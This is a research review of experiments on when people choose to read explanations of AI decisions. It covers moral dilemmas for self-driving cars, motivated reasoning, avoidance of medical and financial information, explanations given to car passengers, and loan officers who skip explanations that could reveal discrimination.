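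The evidence for this pattern is thin. The effect of disagreement differed significantly between the two kinds of scenario (p = 0.013), but the regression as a whole did not predict clicks significantly better than the overall click rate did (p = 0.07). Only 13 of the 56 people in that row declined. People who disagreed with the AI were also not a random selection. Because the AI followed popular opinion, they often held unusual views about whom to save, and such people may differ from others in how much they care about an AI's reasons. The researchers found the pattern only after their planned analyses. It did not recur in a second experiment, which they ran with agreement balanced between the scenarios.

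## When the AI disagrees with one's own judgment: the second self-driving-car experiment

Participants in the first experiment agreed with the AI more often about deaths than about property damage, so Hüholt and her co-authors ran a second experiment in which about half agreed with the AI in each kind of scenario. Participants could again open a free explanation. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed the answers of 492 of the 532 people who finished.

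The researchers used three of the ten pairs of scenarios and tracked how often participants agreed with the AI. When agreement rose too high in one kind of scenario, they showed later participants more of the scenarios in which people tended to disagree. In the end, 53 percent agreed with the AI about property damage and 51 percent about deaths.

Balancing the numbers did not make agreement random, because participants still made their own choices. Since the AI follows popular opinion, the researchers could probably lower agreement about deaths from 71 to 51 percent only by relying on dilemmas that split people more evenly. Participants may also have felt less sure of their choices in those dilemmas. In a cleaner test, researchers would wait for each participant's choice and then pick at random whether to show an AI decision that agreed or disagreed with it. But that would require either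 two AI systems with different priorities or invented decisions.

### Why people might avoid an opposing view

The researchers expected people to open the explanation less often when the AI disagreed with them about deaths. They drew on research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people do this by building a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that the search is one-sided. A loan officer who has approved an applicant might remember similar customers who repaid and overlook those who did not. If people cannot build a reasonable case, they often accept the conclusion they did not want.

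People reason more carefully when their only aim is to be right. Researchers can create this aim by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In experiments that Kunda reviews, participants who were told this relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

Kunda's review mostly leaves out how people choose which information to see. Selective exposure is a preference for information that supports one's own view. In a typical study, participants make a decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and then pick articles from a list, half of which support their decision and half of which oppose it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined such studies and found a moderate preference for supporting information (d = 0.36). *Preference-driven biases in decision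 makers' information search and evaluation* reports that they combined 91 studies and that the result is equivalent to 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one.

The preference was weaker when people held their views without conviction or when those views had little to do with their values. It reversed when opposing information would help people achieve a goal. Someone who has to debate an issue, for example, needs to know the other side's arguments.

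People are especially likely to hold moral views with conviction. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* contrasts these views with preferences and conventions, using the example of legal marijuana. One person supports it because she enjoys the drug, another because most people around him support it, and a third because she thinks it is a question of right and wrong. The third person's view seems as plainly true to her as 2 + 2 = 4. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* adds that people resist weighing such views against costs and benefits. Hüholt and her co-authors therefore expected participants to defend their judgments more strongly when lives were at stake.

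This research applies imperfectly to explanations of AI decisions. Participants in the car experiment could open or decline a single explanation, rather than choose between a supporting text and an opposing one, so declining it did not show that they preferred something more agreeable. Participants who disagreed with the car might also open the explanation hoping to find a bad reason, such as the lower value the car put on old men, so it was not simply an argument against them.

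Some people seek out what they disagree with. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder et al., 2023) reports three experiments with 320 students in an online discussion forum. Participants were more likely to reply to a comment the more it conflicted with their own attitude. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that selective exposure is hard to interpret because people can be motivated to approach opposing information as well as to avoid it. The click rate after disagreement would therefore not prove whether people were open-minded or defensive.

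### Asking people about their motives

The researchers tried to get round this by asking participants about their motives, on scales from 1 to 7. Three questions measured accuracy motivation. Participants said how much they had thought about different factors, whether they cared which decision was best on the facts regardless of what they had chosen, and whether they had wanted the most accurate possible understanding of the situation. Three others measured defence motivation:

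- whether the possibility that the explanation would challenge their view had influenced their decision about looking at it
- how much they had thought about their own original decision when evaluating the AI's
- whether sticking with their own judgment was more important to them than following the AI's

Just before the choice, participants also rated their curiosity and their dissonance discomfort, meaning how uncomfortable, uneasy, bothered, tense or concerned they felt at the thought of reading the explanation. These questions replaced the anxiety questionnaire, so the second experiment can't directly test the first one's finding that anxiety predicted clicks poorly.

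### Who opened the explanation

The averages for the two feelings in this table follow from the dissertation's regressions.

| Scenario and AI's decision | People | Opened the explanation | Curiosity (1–7) | Dissonance discomfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage, AI disagreed | 115 | 91.3% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Property damage, AI agreed | 132 | 78.8% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Deaths, AI disagreed | 119 | 87.4% | 5.4 | 4.4 |
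| Deaths, AI agreed | 126 | 84.9% | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Participants opened 85 percent of the explanations about property damage and 86 percent of those about deaths, so the difference was again not detectable overall (p = 0.730). Hüholt and her co-authors had predicted a lower rate for deaths this time. The click rates from the first experiment implied a gap of about five percentage points once agreement was equal. An experiment of this size would detect a gap that small only about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence against their prediction.

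People were much more likely to open the explanation when the AI disagreed with them about property damage, and slightly more likely when it disagreed about deaths. The researchers had predicted that disagreement would make no difference for property damage and would reduce clicks for deaths.

To test whether agreement worked differently in the two kinds of scenario, the researchers used a logistic regression. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of clicking, where the odds are the chance of clicking divided by the chance of declining:

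log-odds = 2.351 − 0.415 · M − 1.039 · A + 0.831 · M · A

M is 1 for a moral scenario and 0 for property damage, and A is 1 if the AI agreed with the participant and 0 if it did not. For property damage and disagreement, both are 0, so the log-odds are 2.351. That means about 10.5 clicks for every refusal, a click rate of 10.5 / 11.5 = 91.3 percent. If the AI agreed, the log-odds fall to 2.351 − 1.039 = 1.312, which gives 78.8 percent. For deaths, the same steps give 87.4 percent for disagreement and 84.9 percent for agreement. The regression reproduces the rates exactly because it has four coefficients for four groups, so the fit is not evidence for any theory.

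The last coefficient, the interaction (0.831), measures how much smaller the reduction in clicks from agreement was when the scenario involved deaths. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), so the interaction seen in the first experiment did not replicate. However, the new estimate's 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.23 to 1.89, includes both zero and the first experiment's estimate of 1.51, so a real difference is still possible.

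However, the pattern that looked most worrying for oversight in the first experiment disappeared in the second. In the first, only 77 percent of people opened the explanation after the AI made a deadly choice they disagreed with. In the second, which had about twice as many people in that group, 87 percent did.

The dissertation describes agreement as a general predictor of lower demand for explanations, but the significant coefficient of −1.039 (p = 0.008) applies only to property damage. For deaths, the effect is −1.039 + 0.831 = −0.208, a difference of two and a half percentage points that could easily be due to chance.

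### What the motives add

The researchers then added accuracy and defence motivation to the regression. For property damage and an AI that disagreed, the result is:

log-odds = −0.312 + 1.172 · accuracy − 0.807 · defence

Take a participant who scores 5.5 on accuracy and 4.5 on defence, close to the averages for property damage. Her log-odds are −0.312 + 6.446 − 3.632 = 2.502, which gives a predicted click rate of about 92 percent. Each extra point of accuracy motivation multiplies the odds of clicking by about 3.2, while each extra point of defence motivation more than halves them. If the AI agrees with her, the constant changes to −2.572 and the coefficient for defence shrinks to −0.321. These are the predictions for three participants:

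| Accuracy motivation | Defence motivation | AI disagreed | AI agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 92% | 92% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 78% | 88% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 68% | 66% |

The second row illustrates the idea behind the experiment, that a more defensive person is less likely to read the explanation, especially if the AI disagreed with her. The third row suggests that not caring about getting the answer right could matter at least as much, whether or not the AI agrees.

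Participants were more defensive about deaths than about property damage (4.93 against 4.50, p < 0.001), and moral conviction can account for most of the gap. Conviction was 1.62 points higher for deaths, and each additional point of conviction was associated with 0.238 more points of defensiveness. Multiplying the two gives 0.39 of the 0.43-point gap. This fits the theory that people defend a judgment more when they see it as a matter of right and wrong, though the researchers did not vary conviction separately.

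Even so, the extra defensiveness changes the predicted click rate very little. For someone who chose differently from the AI and has the average motives of the property-damage group, it would lower the rate from 92.4 to 89.5 percent. Participants may also have cared slightly more about accuracy when lives were at stake (5.70 against 5.49, p = 0.080). If that difference is real too, the two combined would put the rate at 91.6 percent. Hüholt argues that such opposing motives could cancel out and hide the effect of moral scenarios on clicks. These figures are consistent with that, but they also imply that the hidden effect would be small.

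### Discomfort and curiosity

Dissonance discomfort was much higher for deaths than for property damage, and higher when the AI disagreed with the participant. Among people who disagreed with the AI, each extra point of discomfort was associated with about 28 percent lower odds of clicking (p = 0.008). Discomfort was almost unrelated to clicking among people who agreed with it. This fits cognitive dissonance theory, since an explanation of a decision people already agree with is unlikely to create a conflict.

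The discomfort ratings have an advantage over the defence ratings because participants rated their discomfort before choosing, and the discomfort questions do not mention participants' own judgment. The link under disagreement also remained when the researchers added the two motives to the regression. But these analyses were exploratory, and the link was not significant when the researchers allowed it to differ by kind of scenario instead of by agreement.

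Research on politics also gives reason to be cautious about treating dissonance as a general explanation. If people were mainly avoiding dissonance, those with stronger ideological beliefs should generally be more selective about political information. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs* examined communication about refugees in Germany and found no support for that assumption.

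Hüholt suggests that dissonance discomfort is a more specific sign of threat than the anxiety she measured in the first experiment, which may partly have reflected involvement. This could explain why only discomfort predicted avoidance when the AI disagreed with participants. But the two questionnaires overlap, because both measure whether people feel tense. Comparing them directly would require giving both to the same participants.

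Curiosity no longer differed between the two kinds of scenario (5.24 for deaths and 5.18 for property damage). This supports the view that the fall in curiosity in the first experiment came mostly from uneven agreement. But the effect of agreement again depended on the kind of scenario. Participants were 1.1 points less curious when the AI agreed with them about property damage, but only 0.3 points less when it agreed about deaths (p = 0.005 for the difference).

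People have little to find out from an AI that agrees with them about a concrete column. Hüholt suggests that people stay curious about an AI that shares their moral choice because its explanation could confirm that they were right. They may also stay curious because its reasons could differ from theirs. For example, two people can both swerve to save a group of pedestrians, one because the group includes a child and the other because the group is crossing on green.

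As in the first experiment, people who were more curious clicked more often. Among those who disagreed with the AI, each extra point of curiosity multiplied the odds of clicking by about 1.65. When the researchers added accuracy and defence motivation to the model, this figure fell to about 1.28 and was no longer statistically significant.

Curiosity may still matter. If curiosity makes people want an accurate understanding, and that wish makes them click, then holding accuracy motivation constant removes part of curiosity's effect. The two questionnaires may also measure nearly the same wish, since "I want to know more" is close to wanting the most accurate understanding. Or both may reflect something else, such as general interest in the task. The second experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it does weaken the case for treating curiosity as a cause in its own right, because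 curiosity's link with clicking depends on which other motives the analysis includes.

Researchers could test accuracy motivation directly with the method that Kunda describes. Before showing the AI's decision, they could tell half of the participants that they would have to justify their own judgment. If this half then opened the explanation more often than the other half, it would show that wanting to be accurate leads people to seek explanations, and is not just more common among people who do.

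### Do people look away where scrutiny matters most?

The dissertation warns that explanations may fail as a safeguard "in precisely the cases where moral scrutiny is most needed", because people may become more defensive about moral decisions and avoid the AI's reasons when it disagrees with them. The click rates do not show such avoidance, since only 15 of the 119 people who disagreed with the AI about deaths declined the explanation.

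The argument therefore depends on the motives. The researchers predicted that more defensive people would click less when the AI disagreed with them, and they did (p < 0.001). But the claim about selective avoidance also requires defensiveness to matter more when the AI disagrees than when it agrees. The evidence for that difference falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.069), and it weakens when the regression includes other measures. The published standard errors imply p-values of about 0.11 with the control variables and 0.26 with the two feelings.

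The researchers also estimated how much the extra defensiveness about deaths reduced clicks. The estimate was significant when the AI disagreed (−0.346, p = 0.009) but not when it agreed (−0.138, p = 0.122). These figures provide weaker support than they seem to, because one estimate can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't significant. The difference here comes from the same uncertain interaction.

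The motives are also self-reported, and people may not know why they declined an explanation. The dissertation calls the questions "post-decision", and the first statement about defence refers to the choice about the explanation in the past tense, so participants probably answered after making it. If so, the choice may have influenced their answers. Someone who has just read a long explanation is unlikely to say she didn't want to understand the situation accurately. This could help explain why adding the motives to the regression raised its pseudo-R² so much, from 0.02 to 0.29.

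Some of the questions about defence may measure something else. A participant could truthfully say that the prospect of a challenge influenced her choice because it made her want to look. Someone who compares the AI's decision with her own original one may be checking both carefully. A person who prefers her own judgment to the AI's may distrust the machine or may simply be independent. Human oversight depends on people who are willing to overrule an AI, so that preference should not be treated as a sign of a closed mind.

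Hutmacher and colleagues describe another problem with research on motivated reasoning, which is that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. A participant who thinks that a car should always save the larger group may skip an opposing explanation to protect that view. She may also skip it because her beliefs lead her to expect poor reasons. Both would look the same in the data. Researchers could ask people separately how likely the explanation was to change their mind and how unwelcome that would be.

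People who expected the explanation to be more useful were more likely to click for it. Each extra point on the usefulness scale multiplied the odds of clicking by about 1.8, with the motives and other controls held constant. Some people may therefore decline an explanation because they see no use for it, and designers could address that without having to make people less defensive.

About one in five people did not look at the explanation when the AI agreed with their judgment about property damage, compared with fewer than one in ten when it disagreed. This matters for oversight because a loan officer may be least likely to look into a mistake that he shares with the bank's system. When they disagree, he at least knows that one of them may be wrong. Clicks don't show how long people read an explanation, which experiments on decision support measure separately.

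### Advice for designers, and what it rests on

Hüholt cautions that real consequences could make people more defensive than these imaginary accidents did, but could also make them care more about being right. With repeated use, curiosity about a new kind of scenario may fade while the discomfort remains. She recommends experiments that involve a series of decisions and measure feelings such as outrage, guilt and shame.

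For moral decisions, she recommends designing explanations that people will be willing to read. An explanation should state its scope and limits. It should not imply that the user is a bad person, and it could make clear that disagreeing with the AI is not a moral failure. To encourage people to look for the right answer, designers could point to the concrete consequences of a decision and leave the final choice with the user. They could also show what remains uncertain even when the user and the AI agree. People affected by the decision may be more willing to read an explanation that tells them what they can do next.

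For example, instead of telling a loan officer that their judgment was "inconsistent with the system", a bank could tell them that the two assessments differ and name the fact behind the difference. When the assessments agree, the screen could still mention that the system had no information about the applicant's new job. The click rates better support the second change, because people's interest dropped most when they and the AI agreed.

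Neither experiment compared different explanation designs, so this advice is still a set of hypotheses. Research on other kinds of text suggests that the effects of presentation may be hard to predict. In *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's preference for texts that confirm their views on refugees depends on whether the texts tell a story. Their first experiment, with 548 people, suggested that stories strengthen the preference, but a second with 1,023 people did not support this.

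Higher click rates would also be a poor test of the advice. Hüholt notes that people may read an explanation to feel reassured that they and the AI were right, and then accept the decision more readily without checking it. Designers would need to include some wrong decisions and measure whether people who saw the new explanations rejected more of those wrong decisions.

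## Anxiety when the outcome affects oneself: medical tests and automated cars

In both self-driving-car experiments, participants judged accidents that could not hurt them. Anxiety may have a stronger effect on someone who is waiting for a test result or sitting in the car. She could want an explanation because it would end the uncertainty, or avoid one because she fears what she might learn. Most of the evidence on people who have something to fear from the outcome comes from medicine and finance.

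### Refusing medical results

When James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced, he asked not to learn about a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Many people make similar choices. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 564,497 people in 25 countries and found that about 30 percent avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The share was 24 percent for diabetes, 29 percent for cancer, 32 percent for HIV, 40 percent for Huntington's disease and 41 percent for Alzheimer's.

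This order suggests that people avoid news they cannot act on, since doctors can manage diabetes but cannot cure Huntington's or Alzheimer's. But the diseases also differ in other ways, and the Alzheimer's figure rests on only three studies, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 81 percent. Golman and colleagues cite better evidence from research in which far more people accepted a test when a treatment existed than when none did.

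More anxious people avoided information slightly more often (r = 0.14). If 30 percent of people avoid it overall, this correlation means that about 35 percent of the more anxious half do, compared with 25 percent of the less anxious half. The individual estimates ranged from −0.25 to 0.67, so in some studies anxious people avoided information less. How threatened people felt was unrelated to avoidance on average, but those estimates also ranged from negative to positive (−0.42 to 0.28), so threat may lead some people to seek information and others to avoid it.

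Other factors predicted avoidance better. People avoided information more if they expected others to judge them for their illness (0.36) or felt overwhelmed by information (0.26). They avoided it less if they felt able to manage their health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). Most of the studies were observational, so they cannot show that any of these factors causes avoidance. If the same links hold for AI, more people could avoid a long explanation than a frightening one.

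The link with trust contrasts with what Hunsicker and colleagues found for AI, where people who trusted technical systems cared less about transparency. Perhaps a patient who distrusts doctors sees little point in hearing what they say. A loan applicant could feel the same about a bank's explanation of why it refused the loan.

### Investors who look away

Economists call a similar habit among investors the ostrich effect. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues found in *Financial Attention* that investors logged in to their accounts 9.5 percent less after the market fell. PR Newswire's *Expecting Bad News?*, a press release on the research, puts the sample at 1.1 million investors and says that not checking their accounts may benefit them by keeping them from overreacting to a downturn.

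Many of these investors would already have heard that the market was down, but they put off finding out how much they themselves had lost. An applicant who knows that the bank has refused her but doesn't read the reasons is in a similar position. Fear may not be the only cause, though, since an investor who hates selling at a loss has less reason to log in after the market falls.

Investors also logged in less when traders expected large swings in share prices, as measured by the VIX index. This suggests that uncertainty doesn't always make people look for information.

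### Making people anxious on purpose

*Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes* (Charpentier, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues, 2022) measured people's anxiety directly, rather than relying on investors' login records, which do not show it. The study tested the effect of anxiety with an invented stock market. In each of 200 rounds, participants watched the market rise or fall, then bid up to 99 pence to see the value of their own shares or to keep it hidden. A higher bid made them more likely to get their choice. The shares affected their pay, but seeing the value could not help them because they could not trade.

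In one experiment, 42 people filled in a questionnaire about how anxious they generally are. In another, researchers told half of the 48 participants that they would have to give a five-minute speech on camera to a panel of senior academics who would judge them. This group also had to solve difficult maths problems in under 30 seconds. Their anxiety rose by 6.6 points on a six-item questionnaire, compared with 0.4 points in the control group.

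Anxious people did not bid more for information overall in either experiment. Most participants bid more after the market had moved a lot in either direction, and anxiety strengthened this tendency (p = 0.039 and p = 0.037). Participants also bid more when the market was rising, consistent with the ostrich effect, but only by about a penny per standard deviation of market movement, and anxiety did not reliably change this difference.

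Charpentier and colleagues conclude that anxiety causes people to seek information after large changes, but their analysis supports this less well than their design would allow. They used each person's rise in anxiety as the predictor and held group constant, so they were comparing people who had all received the same threat, or all received none. Some of these people became more anxious than others for reasons the researchers did not control. The experiments were also small. With fewer than 50 people, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.4 or stronger, so the experiments could have missed a moderate overall effect of anxiety.

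Opposing effects could also cancel out in the averages. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, people with more bodily anxiety had a stronger desire for information they could not use, while people with more negative feelings had a weaker one. Total anxiety scores showed no relationship with this desire, as one would expect if the two tendencies offset each other.

Surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest a similar split. Charpentier and colleagues surveyed 1,065 Americans in March 2020 and found that more anxious people read more about the virus, though the reading may have caused some of the anxiety. *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic* found that people who were more anxious in general avoided information less, but people who found the information distressing avoided it more, and this distress was the strongest predictor of avoidance. These findings fit the distinction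 between feeling anxious now and expecting to feel anxious while reading.

Anxiety may lead people to seek information more consistently when they can use it to protect themselves. *A Walk in the Park?* describes an experiment in which participants walked through a virtual city and some encountered a thunderstorm. Among those who encountered the storm, more anxious participants were keener to search for further information (b = 0.30).

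### Monitors and blunters

People also differ in how they cope with a threat. In the 1980s the psychologist Suzanne Miller (not the Miller who surveyed research on explanation) distinguished monitors, who look for information about a threat, from blunters, who distract themselves from it. The dentist question in the first self-driving-car experiment reflects this distinction.

Monitors find uncertainty painful, while blunters suffer more from thinking about the danger. The same increase in anxiety could therefore lead one passenger to ask why the car braked and another to put on headphones. A researcher who averaged their behaviour would find no effect of anxiety.

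The first self-driving-car experiment provided no evidence that coping style affects clicks, but its participants were in no danger, so they had no threat to monitor or blunt.

Avoidance can be a reasonable way to cope. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* warns that clinicians may mistake it for denial. It also notes that people can avoid information just by not asking questions, which is hard for others to recognise. A passenger who never asks an automated car anything may be content or may be afraid of the answer.

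### When passengers want the car to speak

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 38 short driving videos to 18 people in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, an early study of automated cars. Participants imagined they were passengers and rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. The average rating per video ranged from 2.3 to 8.2.

Near-crashes had the strongest link with these ratings (r = 0.18), followed by merging or changing lanes (0.12) and slowing down (0.11). Pedestrians and stop signs had almost no link (0.02 and 0.01). Shen and colleagues conclude that passengers want explanations when something unexpected happens, not whenever the car slows down. But even near-crashes accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. Ratings of the same clip varied widely, with an average standard deviation of 3 points, though participants tended to agree more about emergencies.

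Later work with real traffic supports the finding about emergencies. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a road study by Kim and others in which people preferred explanations in risky situations to a constant stream of information. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China who had used driverless taxis, some only once and one more than a hundred times. Most wanted explanations for emergency braking, accidents and breakdowns, and some also wanted them for routine manoeuvres. All were under 30 and had chosen to take a driverless taxi, so the study probably missed the most fearful people.

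What a passenger can see also matters. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated car. On some rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On others, a selective policy determined whether it announced each event immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all. Participants rated the communication's usefulness from 1 to 7.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Usefulness when the car spoke at once | Selective policy | Usefulness under the selective policy |
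|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | 5.88 | Speak at once | 5.93 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 5.10 | Wait | 4.78 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | 4.71 | Stay silent | 2.39 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 3.98 | Wait | 4.22 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | 3.85 | Stay silent | 2.51 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | 3.56 | Stay silent | 2.44 |

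Each event occurred during only one activity, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the message was useful because of the emergency vehicle or because passengers were looking at their phones. The comparison between policies is more reliable. Passengers found the selective policy much less disruptive (2.14 against 3.71) and somewhat more appropriate, but less useful, so they could value a message and still feel interrupted by it.

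Participants considered silence after a pedestrian crossed about as appropriate as an announcement, presumably because they had seen the pedestrian. Even so, one participant wanted to hear about important events because a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Blind passengers have even more reason to want that confirmation. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), based on interviews with blind and partially sighted people, concludes that timely explanations are critical to their confidence in automated cars.

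### Explanations that calm and explanations that alarm

Most experiments with automated cars measure how explanations affect anxiety. The researchers gave explanations to everyone in a group and then asked how people felt, so these experiments cannot show whether anxious people want explanations.

In one of the earliest studies, *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself to avoid collisions. Depending on the group, a voice said what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or nothing. Students who heard only the reason felt best. Those who heard both felt worst but drove most safely, straying over the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only that the car was braking.

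The result for feelings is less certain than the result for driving. Koo and colleagues write that a higher score means a better mood, but they report a higher average for the people who felt worse. They also report p < 0.001, although their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The score combined anxiety with annoyance and frustration, so the longer message may have irritated students without making them anxious.

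A 2016 experiment by Koo and others found that drivers were less anxious when the car gave its reason before acting. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), however, found that explanations made no significant difference to anxiety (p = 0.666) when 32 people rode in a simulated car that did all the driving. The car either explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, explained them just afterwards, asked for permission or explained nothing. Anxiety averaged only 2.6 on a seven-point scale, so explanations had little to relieve. Du and colleagues suggest that people worry less when they have no part in the driving, whereas Koo's drivers could feel the car overriding them.

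Timing did affect trust, which was highest when the explanation came before the event. Trust was no higher with an explanation afterwards than with no explanation. But the drives contained different events, such as heavy traffic in one and an abruptly stopped truck in another, so timing may not account for all of the difference. The best timing probably also depends on the message. A passenger can prepare for a sudden stop only if the warning comes first, but news of a delayed arrival can wait, and Hamid and colleagues found that passengers preferred to hear it later.

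Explanations can also alarm passengers by revealing the car's mistakes. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) compared vague explanations, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign", with specific ones that named the traffic light's colour or the type of vehicle ahead. In one of the 22 specific explanations, the car mistook another car for a van, though this did not affect its driving. The 39 participants felt a stronger urge to take control with specific explanations than with vague ones, but their anxiety was similar.

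Every participant heard explanations on every ride, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation had a positive effect on anxiety, although Omeiza and colleagues say both did. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) added a ride in which the specific explanations revealed many more errors, and anxiety rose. The two papers give identical figures for their participants, so they probably report on the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

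Designers have reason to give specific explanations even when these make passengers more anxious. A passenger whose car keeps confusing cars with vans has some reason to worry, even if the confusion has been harmless so far. A vague explanation would keep her calmer by hiding the confusion, which is what someone checking the car would most need to know about. The students in Koo's study drove best with the message they liked least, so how people feel about an explanation is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

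A silent car may not calm passengers either. In the experiment by Hamid and colleagues, the pupils of passengers watching the road widened more when the car stayed silent about an event than when it spoke. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as emotion, so these passengers may have been tense or concentrating harder.

### Do anxious passengers want more explanation?

None of these car studies measured passengers' anxiety and then let them choose whether to hear an explanation. The closest evidence comes from people's driving habits and their trust in automated cars.

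In Shen and colleagues' study, aggressive drivers rated explanations as less necessary than cautious drivers did (r = −0.14). The researchers classed people as aggressive if they usually drove too fast, changed lanes needlessly or described themselves that way. Cautious drivers may want explanations more because they worry more about accidents, or because they pay more attention to the road. More attentive participants also rated explanations as more necessary (r = 0.19).

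Hamid and colleagues found a much stronger link with trust. The less participants had trusted automated cars before the experiment, the less appropriate they found the selective policy compared with constant announcements (r = 0.79). Wary passengers seem to want constant announcements, which supports the idea that people seek explanations to end uncertainty. But a passenger can distrust a car without being anxious, and the people Deng and He interviewed gave several reasons for their unease, including loss of control and doubts about the designers' experience of real roads.

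Wanting messages about traffic may also differ from wanting reasons for a decision. When a car announces that an ambulance is approaching, the passenger learns what is happening and is often reassured that the car has detected it. An explanation of a refused loan or an AI's cancer diagnosis is more likely to contain bad news about the person reading it. Anxiety could make people want such announcements more and such explanations less.

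Researchers could test the effect of anxiety by making some passengers nervous and counting how many press a button to hear the car's reasons. Charpentier's threat of a speech would work better than a staged near-miss because it has nothing to do with the car. A near-miss would surprise passengers as well as frighten them, and surprise makes people curious. To find out whether passengers avoid bad news in particular, the researchers could tell some of them that the explanation might reveal a fault in the car.

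## When knowing costs money or comfort: the loan-officer experiments

A loan officer may avoid an explanation of an AI's decision to protect his bonus as well as his peace of mind. If the explanation shows him that the bank's AI marks women down, he can lend to a riskier applicant and perhaps lose money, or he can follow the system knowing that it discriminates. If he doesn't read the explanation, he can follow the system without facing that choice. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran two experiments on how much people want explanations when money is at stake. Chan published them as a Harvard working paper in November 2025 and as a National Bureau of Economic Research paper in May 2026.

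### Two borrowers and a one-dollar bonus

In the main experiment, online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They read profiles of two unemployed borrowers, with details such as race, gender and income. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. In the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants could follow the AI and approve one $10,000 loan, or override it and approve both. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, instead describes the task as dividing one interest-free $10,000 loan between the two borrowers.

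The borrowers and the money were real. Chan told participants that if their response was drawn at random, their answers alone would determine what the lender did. He excluded anyone who misunderstood this, failed an attention check or looked like a bot. He planned for 2,500 participants, split evenly between two payment groups. One group received a flat bonus of 50 cents. The other group's bonus was $1 but depended on repayment, so approving the high-risk borrower could cost them money.

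Some participants always saw an explanation of the AI's rating, some never did, and the rest could choose. Before choosing, some read a hint that the AI might have used financial factors, and others that it might have used demographics. The explanation came in three versions. The shortest vaguely described how a neural network predicts risk. A longer one added the financial facts that had made the borrower look risky, and the longest also showed how much race and gender had affected the rating.

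The two longer versions used SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Suppose a model puts a borrower's risk at 20 percent before it uses any facts about her. Adding only the gap in her employment gives 40 percent, adding only her debts gives 30 percent, and adding both gives 60 percent. The gap raises the risk by 20 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 25 points. The debts' share, calculated the same way, is 15 points, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 40. If race is one of the features, it also gets a share, and anyone who opens the explanation can see how much it counted against the borrower.

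### Taking the prediction and leaving the reasons

About 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation when given the option. Chan planned to give only about a quarter of the participants a choice about seeing the rating, so the two percentages come partly from different people.

Even so, 45 percent is far below the 85 percent or more who opened explanations in the self-driving-car experiments. Effort may account for much of the difference. In the first of those experiments, everyone waited ninety seconds whether or not they read the explanation, but online workers who skip a page usually finish sooner and so earn more per hour.

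Effort explains the effect of the bonus less well. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the rating, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, the gap was about 10 points. For some participants, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, and the gap between the payment groups almost vanished, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

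We would expect someone who dislikes reading or wants to finish quickly to skip an explanation about phone numbers as readily as one about race. The bonus was the same in both cases, but the explanation about phone numbers could not reveal discrimination. Chan therefore considers the pattern consistent with wilful ignorance, choosing not to learn how one's actions affect other people in order to keep an excuse for acting selfishly. This differs from defence motivation because the person is protecting her pay and her conscience, and may not yet have reached a conclusion to defend.

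It is less clear how far the gap closed. In the 2025 abstract, which the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reprints, Chan wrote that the effect "disappeared" when he hid the demographics or presented the explanations as purely financial. In the 2026 version, he wrote that it "faded". The later wording is safer. If each group had 300 people, for example, the margin of error would be about 8 points for one gap and about 11 points for the difference between two gaps, so it would be hard to tell a gap of 10 points from no gap.

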